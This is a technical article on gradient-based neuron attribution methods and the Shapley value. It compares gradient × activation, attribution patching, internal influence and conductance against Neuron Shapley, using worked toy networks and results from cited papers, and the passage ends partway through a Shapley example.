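# The limits of gradient-based neuron attribution: fair credit, cross-layer interactions and non-differentiable metrics

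## What a neuron score is meant to measure

Neuron attribution gives each unit in a neural network a score for how much it contributes to what the network does. The scores that take the least computation use gradients, the derivatives that training software already computes. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) proposed an alternative score from game theory and argued that gradient scores, among other faults, divide credit unfairly, miss interactions between distant layers and need a differentiable performance metric. Whether these criticisms hold depends largely on what a score is meant to measure, because "importance" can mean more than one thing.

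### A network with two neurons

A neural network is a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. This gives a single number, the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, so afterward only the activations vary from input to input. Researchers use the word "neuron" somewhat loosely. In image networks, they often score a whole filter, a feature detector applied across the entire image, as one neuron. In language models, they usually mean the hidden units of each layer's feed-forward block (the MLP).

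A network with one input, x, and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Neuron A has activation a = 3x and neuron B has activation b = x (both are zero when x is negative). The output is a + 2b − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. When x = 1, the activations are a = 3 and b = 1, and the output is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

Before scoring the two neurons, we must pick a metric, the single number whose credit the scores will share out. Here it is the output, 4. For a language model, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's score for the correct form of a verb minus its score for the wrong form, such as "are" against "is". Ghorbani and Zou often use an image classifier's accuracy over many images. A different metric can give a very different ranking. When Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of one classifier, Inception-v3,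 for accuracy and for how far each filter helped an attacker who doctors the images, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

The derivative of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when that activation changes slightly and the other neuron's activation stays fixed. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. Raising a from 3 to 3.01 changes the output to 4.01, while raising b from 1 to 1.01 changes it to 4.02.

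Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a baseline, a value that stands for "absent", and rerunning the rest of the network. With a baseline of zero, ablating A reduces the metric to 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, a drop of 3, and ablating B reduces it to 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, a drop of 2. These drops are the leave-one-out effects of A and B.

Researchers can choose different baselines. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use zero. Ghorbani and Zou hold a filter at its mean output over a set of images, so that later layers still receive a signal with the usual average. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the neuron's activation on a second prompt, for example one about Beijing where the first was about Barcelona. In the small network, if x is never negative and averages 0.5 over the data,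 the mean activations are 1.5 and 0.5. Using these as baselines reduces the leave-one-out effects from 3 and 2 to 1.5 and 1. A leave-one-out effect therefore depends on both the neuron and the baseline, so two studies that ablate differently may disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

### Sensitivity, removal and shares

People score neurons because a network has far too many to study one at a time. Some use the scores to choose which neurons to look at. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 and then made pictures of what the top ones respond to; for the class "zebra", one of them responds to diagonal stripes. Others want to know which neurons to remove. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a gradient method to find harmful neurons. Still others want to edit what a model computes. Arora and colleagues found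 small sets of neurons in a Llama model that carry an intermediate step of reasoning, from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

These users need different things from a score, so either ranking of A and B in the small network can be correct, depending on the use. Someone who plans to nudge an activation needs to know the sensitivity, which is twice as high for B as for A. For deleting a neuron, the relevant measure is the loss on removal, which is higher for A, by 3 to 2.

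*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) draws the same distinction for inputs. Its example models a person's capital in ten years' time as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person holds 100,000 euros in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 euros to the final capital and the second contributes 10,000. The paper calls the derivatives local scores and the contributions global scores, where "global" means relative to a baseline.

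In that linear model, the two removal effects add up to the total, so they also serve as shares of it. In the two-neuron network, the leave-one-out effects add up to 5, but the total to share out is only 4, because the metric is 4 with both neurons working and 0 with both ablated. Scores must sum to the total if they are to show what fraction of a behaviour each neuron accounts for. This requirement is called completeness in the attribution literature and efficiency in game theory.

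To see where the extra 1 comes from, we need to list the metric's value for every possible set of working neurons. This list is called the ablation game. Each entry, v(S), is the metric when only the neurons in the set S keep their activations and all others are set to their baseline values, without retraining the network. With two neurons, the game has four entries.

| Neurons left working (S) | a | b | Metric v(S) |
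|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A raises the output by 2 when added first and by 3 when B is already present. B raises it by 1 when added first and by 2 after A. The difference comes from the −1 in the output formula. This term has no effect when both neurons are absent, because the output cannot fall below zero, but it subtracts the full 1 once either neuron is present. It therefore reduces the contribution of whichever neuron is added first, whereas leave-one-out effects treat each neuron as though it were added last. The Shapley value, one game-theoretic rule for dividing credit, averages over the possible orders and gives A 2.5 and B 1.5. With the mean baselines of 1.5 and 0.5, the order doesn't matter because the output never reaches zero. The metric with both neurons ablated is 1.5, which leaves 2.5 to share,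 and the effects of 1.5 and 1 add up to that total.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods for scoring input features by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. For neurons, the first two choices determine the values in the table, and the third determines how to turn them into scores. The leave-one-out effect uses the bottom row and the rows with one neuron missing. The Shapley value uses every row. A derivative at the actual input uses only the network's slope at the bottom row, so anything it implies about the other rows is extrapolation.

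Shilov and colleagues filled in a real table of this kind. They had found six neurons, spread over six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On 100 prompts, they switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and tried all 64 subsets of the six. Their metric was the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 4.56 with all six neurons removed and 0.06 with all six present, so together they reduced it by about 4.5. With only one neuron present, from layer 14, the divergence was 0.68. Yet removing any one neuron from the full six, including that one, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. The neurons are largely substitutes for one another, so removing them one at a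 time gives every member of an effective group a score near zero. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

In the two-neuron network, the removal effects instead sum to more than the total. In both cases, treating leave-one-out effects as shares gives the wrong answer. Criticism of gradient scores therefore has to take into account that ablating one neuron at a time is not a neutral standard of fairness.

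### The charges of 2020

In their discussion of related work, Ghorbani and Zou cite two examples of methods that extend gradient scores from inputs to neurons. Conductance, introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), measures how much of the change in output between a baseline input and the actual input passes through a given neuron. Internal influence, introduced by Klas Leino and colleagues in the same year, averages the derivative over a chosen set of inputs. Ghorbani and Zou call such methods very useful but list four drawbacks. The scores "do not satisfy the fair credit allocation properties", meaning the conditions that the Shapley value meets. The scores cover only interactions between neurons in nearby layers. The methods mostly explain the prediction for one sample and leave out the model's global behaviour. They also need a task whose gradient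 with respect to the activations exists, whereas Neuron Shapley treats the metric as a black box that takes in a network and returns a number.

The paper does not prove the claim in this sentence. It does prove that the Shapley value has the properties it lists, and it reports experiments in which Neuron Shapley beats conductance at finding filters whose removal matters. But the sentence names no property that conductance or internal influence breaks, gives no example of an interaction that either misses, and does not define "nearby". Each criticism needs a separate test because it may hold for one gradient score and fail for another.

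The complaint about single predictions is the weakest of the four, and the word "mostly" already softens it. Dhamdhere and colleagues present conductance as a measure for one input or a set of inputs, and they report that filters with high average conductance over the images of a class are good predictors of that class. When the global metric is an average of differentiable quantities, such as the mean log-probability of the right answer, averaging the scores for single inputs gives a gradient score for that metric, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Ghorbani and Zou themselves apply conductance to a whole class when they compare the methods on images of carousels.

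Averaging a neuron's effects over many prompts loses information. Kramár and colleagues found cases where a neuron affected only one prompt, for example because it responded to a particular name, so its average effect was small. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, which is why Kramár and colleagues average absolute values in their gradient estimate. Neuron Shapley has the same weakness because it requires the score for a sum of metrics to equal the sum of the scores for each metric. If a neuron helps on one image and hurts on the next, those effects cancel in its score.

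### Why gradient scores are still in use

Ablation shows directly what happens without a neuron, but testing every neuron this way in a large model takes so much computation that researchers use derivatives to estimate the effects instead. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, count a neuron separately at each token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, because its activation differs from one token to the next. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such neuron nodes. Testing each by intervention takes one run of the model per node. At a thousand runs a second, one prompt would take a month, and the results would cover only the effects of changing one node at a time. The full ablation game doubles in size with every neuron added. Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut they study, needs only two forward runs and one backward run to estimate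 the effect of every node for a pair of prompts.

Ghorbani and Zou report that Neuron Shapley and conductance needed about the same number of passes through the network in their experiments. They used image classifiers with 2,976 and 17,216 filters, and relied on sampling that concentrates on the top 100. A language model has millions of neurons, even before counting each one separately at every token. At that scale, even the more careful gradient methods can require too much compute. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that integrating gradients along a path takes several passes per example, which makes scoring every neuron in a model of 4 to 20 billion parameters computationally demanding.

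So researchers still choose neurons by gradient. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures. They ruled out masking neurons one by one because it would take too much computation. Instead, they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, then filtered out those that merely respond to the format of the question or to the names of countries. Suppressing the selected neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered scores on cultural knowledge tests by up to 30% and left scores on general language tests largely unchanged.

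Shilov and colleagues used nearly the same score on ten million prompts and compared it with alternatives in a smaller trial. For each score, they counted the prompts on which the method found a small group of neurons that was both necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution. Activation times gradient succeeded on 9.94% of prompts, the gradient alone on 6.31%, and activation alone on 2.72%, which was no better than a control with shuffled groups. The gradient alone therefore predicts the effect of removing neurons less well than activation times gradient, but much better than activation alone.

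Most of this work uses the gradient only to choose which neurons to test. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends gradient ranking as a first step when there are many candidates, and notes that researchers typically check the result with an intervention. This check catches neurons whose gradient scores are too high, but not those whose scores are too low, because they are never tested. Kramár and colleagues point out that the only complete remedy is to test every node, which requires the computation they set out to avoid. Shilov and colleagues list unreliable attribution among the possible reasons why their method leaves about nine prompts in ten unexplained.

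## How the gradient-based scores are computed

To train a network, software runs it forward on an input to get the metric, then works backward through the layers using the chain rule. One backward run gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in the network, however many neurons it has. All gradient-based scores start from these derivatives, but they differ in the inputs at which they take the derivatives and in what they multiply the derivatives by.

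### Scores from one backward run

The simplest is gradient × activation. If F is the metric and y is a neuron's activation on the input at hand, the score is

y · ∂F/∂y

In the two-neuron network at x = 1, this gives 3 × 1 = 3 for A and 1 × 2 = 2 for B. Each product estimates how far the metric would fall if the neuron's activation went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the activation falls. That assumption holds here because the output stays above zero when either neuron is ablated alone, so the scores equal the leave-one-out effects.

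Attribution patching makes the same kind of estimate for activation patching, in which a researcher swaps a neuron's activation for its value on a second prompt instead of setting it to zero. The estimated change in the metric is

(y₂ − y) · ∂F/∂y

where y₂ is the activation on the second prompt and the derivative comes from the first. If the second input to the two-neuron network is x = 0.5, the estimated changes are (1.5 − 3) × 1 = −1.5 for A and (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 for B, both correct. With y₂ = 0, the formula is gradient × activation with the sign reversed. In large models the estimate can miss neurons that matter, a drawback that Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, mention when they explain their own choice of method for a text-ranking model.

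### Averaging the derivative over many inputs

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, wanted to describe how a network treats a whole class of images. Their score, internal influence, leaves out the activation and averages the derivative alone:

∫ (∂F/∂y) · P(x) dx

Here P is a distribution over inputs, which the user chooses along with the layer and the metric. If P contains a single image, the score is the derivative at that image. If P covers all images of cats, the score is the derivative averaged over those images. The metric can also be the difference between two class scores. Leino and colleagues used one such metric, a classifier's score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible", and found that the most influential filter in one middle layer picked out the car's hard top.

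The average derivative is the only score that satisfies five requirements. First, in a linear model, a neuron's influence must equal its coefficient, whatever its activation. Second, the score must depend only on how the network behaves on inputs that the distribution P can produce, because its behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable. The other three requirements are more technical.

As a test, Leino and colleagues kept only a few of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, those with the most positive and most negative influence on one class, and used the reduced network to recognise that class. They set the other neurons in the layer to zero. The share of chainsaw images recognised rose from 0.14 to 0.71, and the share of pelicans from 0.65 to 0.95, with no false alarms in either case. Choosing neurons by their average activation gave only 0.21 and 0.79. These are best cases, since they tried many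 group sizes and reported the one that recognised the most images. Even so, the comparison shows that a strongly active neuron may contribute little to the decision.

### From Integrated Gradients to conductance

Conductance builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring inputs that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A derivative at the actual input can be zero even though the output changed a great deal on the way there. The method therefore starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the derivatives along the way. The point a fraction α of the way along is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of input i, for example one pixel, is

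IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

with the derivative taken at each point of the line in turn.

These scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the total change in the metric, F(x) − F(x′). This is because the metric changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ over all the inputs as α increases, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. In practice, a sum over a finite number of points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if the error is too large.

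Dhamdhere and colleagues split each input's score according to the hidden neurons it passes through. If no connection skips a given hidden layer, an input can affect the output only through the neurons of that layer. The chain rule then gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where yⱼ is the activation of neuron j and the sum covers the whole layer. Substituting this into the formula for Integrated Gradients produces one term for each neuron. The term for neuron j is its conductance for input i:

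(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

A neuron's total conductance is the sum of these terms over all the inputs. The total conductances of a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), because they group the terms of the Integrated Gradients scores by neuron instead of by input.

In the two-neuron network with baseline x′ = 0, the output stays at zero until x reaches 0.2 and then rises by 5 for each unit of x. A contributes 3 of this slope, because a rises by 3 per unit of x and the output rises by 1 per unit of a. B contributes the other 2. The slope applies over a stretch of 0.8, so the conductances are 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which sum to the full output of 4.

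Keeping a separate term for each input also lets researchers trace a neuron's contribution back to parts of the input. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters whose conductance on the sentence "this is not good" came strongly from the words "not good". They then searched about 4,000 other sentences for high conductance through the same filters. Many of the matches contained negations or qualifications, though some were errors.

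### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

The definition of conductance requires the derivative of every hidden neuron with respect to every input, which standard software computes poorly. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) suggest in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is because the software is designed to compute derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs, whereas a hidden layer has many outputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images because the computation scaled badly.

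Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these extra derivatives are unnecessary. Their derivation starts from the total conductance of neuron j:

Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

The factor ∂F/∂yⱼ is the same for every input i. The sum can therefore move inside the integral and collect only the other factors:

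Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · [Σᵢ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] dα

On the straight line, input i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is dxᵢ/dα. Each term in the brackets is thus the neuron's response to one input multiplied by the speed at which that input moves. By the chain rule, these terms add up to the speed at which the neuron's own activation changes, dyⱼ/dα. This leaves

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

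Conductance can now be computed without treating each input separately. As the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer's activations trace a curve from their baseline values to their actual ones. A neuron's conductance is the sum, along this curve, of the metric's slope with respect to that neuron multiplied by the change in the neuron's activation. This sum is a path integral, and Shrikumar and colleagues named this way of computing conductance Neuron Integrated Gradients.

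In code, the integral becomes a sum over n steps. With xₖ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), the score is

Σₖ (∂F/∂yⱼ at xₖ) · [yⱼ(xₖ) − yⱼ(xₖ₋₁)], for k = 1 to n

Each step needs one forward and one backward run, which cover every neuron in the layer. The number of steps affects the result. In the two-neuron network, four steps give scores of 3 and 2, because all four points (x = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) lie where the output is already rising. These scores are wrong because they sum to 5, when the correct total is 4. Ten steps give the correct scores of 2.4 and 1.6, if the slope exactly at the bend counts as zero.

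With a single step, the sum reduces to the derivative at the actual input times the difference between the actual and baseline activations. This is attribution patching with the sign reversed and the baseline input as the second prompt. The table compares the four scores for the two-neuron network at x = 1.

| Score | Formula | Runs needed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | y · ∂F/∂y | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 2 |
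| Attribution patching, second input x = 0.5 | (y₂ − y) · ∂F/∂y | 2 forward, 1 backward | −1.5 | −1 |
| Internal influence, averaged from x = 0 to x = 1 | average of ∂F/∂y | 1 forward and 1 backward per input | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Conductance, baseline x = 0 | ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα | n forward and n backward per input | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Captum, a PyTorch library, has a built-in function for conductance, and its *Layer Attribution* page refers users to both conductance papers. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the number of passes for Integrated Gradients as steps times examples. By the same count, conductance with 50 steps on 1,000 images takes 50,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 1,000 for gradient × activation.

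Shrikumar and colleagues also tested whether the extra steps improved accuracy. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they picked the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and reset them to the black-image values. They compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for ten-step conductance and 255.3 for the one-step version, which they call gradient × difference-from-reference. Conductance took 564 seconds, compared with 14 for the one-step version. They warn against expecting such close agreement elsewhere, because a single derivative fails when the output has flattened out. A third method, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back through the network in place of derivatives, had an error of 145.7. However, it can give different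 scores to two networks that compute the same function.

### Three failures worked by hand

Dhamdhere and colleagues justify the extra computation with three small examples. Each has a single hidden neuron, so a score that represents a share of the output change should give that neuron the entire change. Two of the examples contain misprints, which appear in both the 2018 version of the paper and the version published in 2019.

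The first example shows saturation, where the output stops responding to a neuron it still depends on. A neuron has activation y = 2x, and the output is min(y, 1). Moving from the baseline x = 0 to x = 1 raises y from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. At y = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient × activation is 2 × 0 = 0, even though ablating the neuron would remove the whole output. Conductance adds up the slope as y increases, which is 1 from y = 0 to y = 1 and 0 afterward, and gives the correct total of 1. The paper prints the output as max(y, 1), but the derivative of that function at y = 2 is 1, so the paper's explanation fits only min(y, 1).

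In the second example, gradient × activation gives too high a score. The neuron has activation y = x, and the network's output is max(y − 1, 0), so the output is 0 until y exceeds 1. For a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, the output is ε. The derivative is 1, so the score is 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, removing the neuron lowers the output by 0.01, but its score is 1.01. Its conductance is ε, because the slope is zero until y reaches 1. The paper prints the input as 1 − ε and gives the derivative as 1, but the derivative there is 0 and gradient × activation would correctly give 0. The failure occurs just above the threshold. The same effect, on a smaller scale, makes the scores of 3 and 2 in the two-neuron network add up to more than the total of 4.

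Attribution patching also fails in both examples if the second input is the baseline. It estimates no change in the first example and a drop of 1 + ε in the second.

The third example, on internal influence, is correct as printed. The hidden neuron has activation y = −x, and the output equals y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Internal influence is +1 for every choice of inputs, because the slope of the output with respect to y is always 1. Conductance is −1, because it multiplies that slope by the change in y, which is −1. An ordinary neuron cannot have a negative activation, but the two scores also differ in sign whenever a neuron is less active on the actual input than on the baseline.

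The +1 is correct if the user wants a sensitivity, but it has the wrong sign if the user wants a share of the change from the baseline. In their reply, Leino and colleagues argue that influence scores need not satisfy completeness, because influence measures sensitivity while attribution measures how much of the output belongs to a neuron. They suspect that both are useful. Gradient × activation is harder to defend this way in the saturation and overshoot examples, because there it also misjudges the effect of removing the neuron.

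### The experiments in the conductance paper

Small examples in which a score fails don't show how often it fails in a trained network, so Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with ablations in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they found the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time, and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score. They repeated this procedure for the other methods, so each correlation between attribution scores and drops covers only the filters that method ranked highest.

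The correlation between score and drop was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. In the sentiment network, on 100 sentences, the figures were 0.99, 0.88, −0.43 and 0.19. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative value to the factors that internal influence leaves out. One of these, the numerical coding of the words, was mostly negative in this network, so the sign problem from the third example also occurred in a real model. The comparison covers only one form of internal influence, because Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged the derivative along the line from baseline to input, whereas Leino and colleagues usually average over real images.

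Gradient × activation ranked first in both networks, but the paper describes its advantage as partly artificial. The test switches off one filter while all the others keep their activations, which amounts to measuring a derivative over a large step. Gradient × activation estimates the effect of this same step from the same starting point. Conductance tracks how the output changes as all the filters rise together from the baseline, so it can differ from the single-filter effect when the filters interact. In the two-neuron network, gradient × activation also matches the ablation effects exactly and conductance does not, although only the conductances sum to the right total.

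This is a reasonable argument against using the test to judge how well a score divides credit. But the test does measure how well a score predicts the effect of removing one filter, and the score that needs less computation did better at this in these two networks.

In a second experiment, switching off filters cumulatively in order of conductance changed the classifier's prediction after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten filters, and none needed more than 16. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. The prediction clearly depends on the filters with the highest conductance. The paper gives no corresponding count for gradient × activation, so the experiment does not show which of the two leading scores requires fewer removals to change the prediction.

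The 2019 version replaces the ablation tests in its main text with a feature-selection test. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random. They scored the filters on about 30 images per class, kept the few with the highest combined scores for any class, and trained a simple linear classifier on only those filters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on about 20 further images per class, combined over the four sets.

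| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance led at every size, but its advantage over gradient × activation shrank from 12 points with five filters to 3 with twenty. On the water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence was ahead by about one image. The pattern was similar in a text task, sorting questions by the type of answer they require, such as a number or a date. Dhamdhere and colleagues used 2,265 questions to choose the filters and 566 to test them. With five filters, accuracy was 86.58% for conductance, 80.58% for internal influence, 73.16% for gradient × activation and 54.17% for activation. With twenty,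 all four methods fell between 91% and 94%.

Feature selection measures how well a new classifier can tell the classes apart using a few filters. A filter can help the new classifier without contributing much to the original network's decision, so the test supports conductance as a way to find informative filters more than as a way to divide credit among them.

### What the path and the baseline still decide

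Conductance fixes all three failures from the worked examples. It includes the part of the path before the output flattens, it excludes the part before a threshold, and its sign reflects how the neuron's activation actually changes. Its scores within each layer also add up to the right total, but many other ways of dividing the credit would too, and the division that conductance produces depends on the path.

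The 2019 paper shows that any neuron score that meets three conditions, including completeness, must be a path integral or a mixture of path integrals. The proof covers only activations that take a limited number of distinct values, and the theorem does not determine which path to use. Dhamdhere and colleagues reject a straight line in the hidden layer, which treats the activations as inputs, because the resulting neuron scores can contradict the input scores.

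The paper's example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both go from 0 to 1, and an output equal to their product. Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. The hidden layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, and the rest of the network computes √y₁ · y₂, which equals the same product. Since y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂, each should also score ½. On a straight line in the hidden layer, y₁ and y₂ both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1, and the score of y₁ is the integral of ½√t, which is ⅓. The paper prints ⅔ because it drops the factor ½, but either value contradicts the expected ½. Conductance follows the curve y₁ = t², y₂ = t, and gives ½ to each.

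The same paper blurs this distinction when it says that Shrikumar and colleagues treat the hidden activations as inputs. Their method follows the hidden activations along the curve they trace as the input changes, so its scores are the same as conductance.

The curve has its own disadvantage, because an activation can rise and then fall along it. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that earlier proofs about path methods came from cost-sharing theory, where every quantity moves in one direction. To restore the results for neural networks, they add the condition that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values toward their actual ones.

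Conductance can break this condition in a hidden layer. Suppose that x goes from 0 to 2, that neuron C rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and that neuron D rises steadily from 0 to 2. The output is c + d − 1, or zero if that is negative, so it never falls when either neuron rises. The output starts to rise at x = 0.5. From there C climbs by 0.5 and then drops by 1, so its conductance is −0.5, while D's is 1.5. Yet C is inactive at both ends of the path, and ablating it on the actual input changes nothing. A straight path between the same endpoints in the hidden layer would give C zero and D the full 1. The path that agrees with the input scores can therefore give a negative score to a neuron that is inactive on the actual input.

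The scores also depend on the baseline, which is chosen separately. If the two-neuron network starts from x = 0.5 instead of 0, the conductances fall from 2.4 and 1.6 to 1.5 and 1, because the output changes less between the baseline and the input. With a black baseline image, black pixels never change along the path. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, those pixels then get no credit even when they matter, for example in a picture of a blackbird, and they contribute nothing to a hidden neuron's conductance. Some researchers average the scores over a black and a white baseline, or use many training images as baselines. The averaged scores then sum to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baselines.

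Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing the numerical codes of all the words with zeros. Vast and colleagues tested this on a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They wanted a baseline that would bring the gap between the model's probability for "relevant" and its probability for "not relevant" close to zero. Across 1,000 examples, "relevant" led by an average of 1 with the original text, 0.67 with everything replaced by zeros, and 1 with only the query blanked. They chose to replace the whole text with the filler symbol that pads short inputs because this reduced the average gap to 0.21. Conductance attributes only the change from the baseline, so it still leaves 0.21 of the gap unassigned.

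## What fair credit allocation requires

Many ways of dividing credit add up to the right total, so fairness requires further conditions. Ghorbani and Zou take theirs from cooperative game theory, which studies how people might divide what they earn together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule meets a short list of conditions for a fair division. His conditions apply to neuron scores if we treat the neurons as players and the ablation game v(S) as the earnings of each group S.

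### Four conditions and one formula

- Null neurons: a neuron that never changes v, whichever other neurons are working, scores zero.
- Symmetry: two neurons score the same if they are exchangeable, meaning that adding either one to any set that contains neither gives the same metric.
- Additivity: if a metric is the sum of two others, each neuron's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two.
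- Completeness: the scores sum to v(all) − v(none), the metric with every neuron working minus the metric with every neuron ablated.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) state all four properties separately in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*. Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three. They define a partition of the metric as scores that sum to v(all), so completeness is part of the definition, and they call the Shapley value the unique partition with those three properties.

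This version omits v(none), which leads to a contradiction. Suppose a metric stays at 0.5 whatever we ablate. Every neuron is then null and must score zero, yet the scores must sum to 0.5. Game theorists avoid the problem by assuming that v(none) is zero, but the accuracy of a fully ablated network rarely is. Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier is 98% accurate on test images that split about 60 to 40 between two classes. If the fully ablated network gives every image the same answer, it still scores 60% or 40%, which leaves only 38 or 58 points to divide among the neurons.

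The one rule that meets all four conditions gives neuron i the score

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where n is the number of neurons, the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula first averages what neuron i adds to sets of one size, then averages over the n possible sizes. Averaging over all the orders in which neurons can be added gives the same result, because in a random order neuron i is equally likely to come at any position.

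### Why only one rule qualifies

The proof starts with very simple games. Each game is defined by a set of neurons R and has value 1 if all of R is present and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside R never change the value, so their scores are zero. The neurons in R are interchangeable, so their scores are equal. Since the scores must sum to 1, each neuron in R gets 1/|R|.

Every ablation game is a weighted sum of these simple games. The weight on the game for R is

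c(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) · v(T)

with the sum running over every subset T of R. For a single neuron, the weight is the metric with that neuron alone minus the metric with none. For a pair, it is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is the interaction between the two neurons when all others are ablated. Additivity then leaves no freedom: a neuron's score must be the sum of c(R)/|R| over all the sets R that contain it. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the weights are 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for the pair. Splitting the pair's weight equally gives 2.5 and 1.5, as before. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) also writes the Shapley value this way and calls the weights the Möbius transform of the game.

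Ghorbani and Zou make the same argument in their appendix and claim to use only their three listed properties. But they also assume completeness when they write that a scheme "has to divide" the payoff of 1 among the neurons. Without that assumption the conclusion fails, because a rule that gives every neuron zero and a rule that doubles every Shapley value both have all three properties.

### Three neurons, two of them substitutes

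Suppose a metric is 1 if neuron 1 and at least one of neurons 2 and 3 are working, and 0 otherwise. The neurons can be added in six orders. Neuron 1 raises the metric from 0 to 1 unless it comes first, so it does this in four orders. In the other two, the second neuron added raises the metric. This is neuron 2 in one order and neuron 3 in the other. The Shapley values of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

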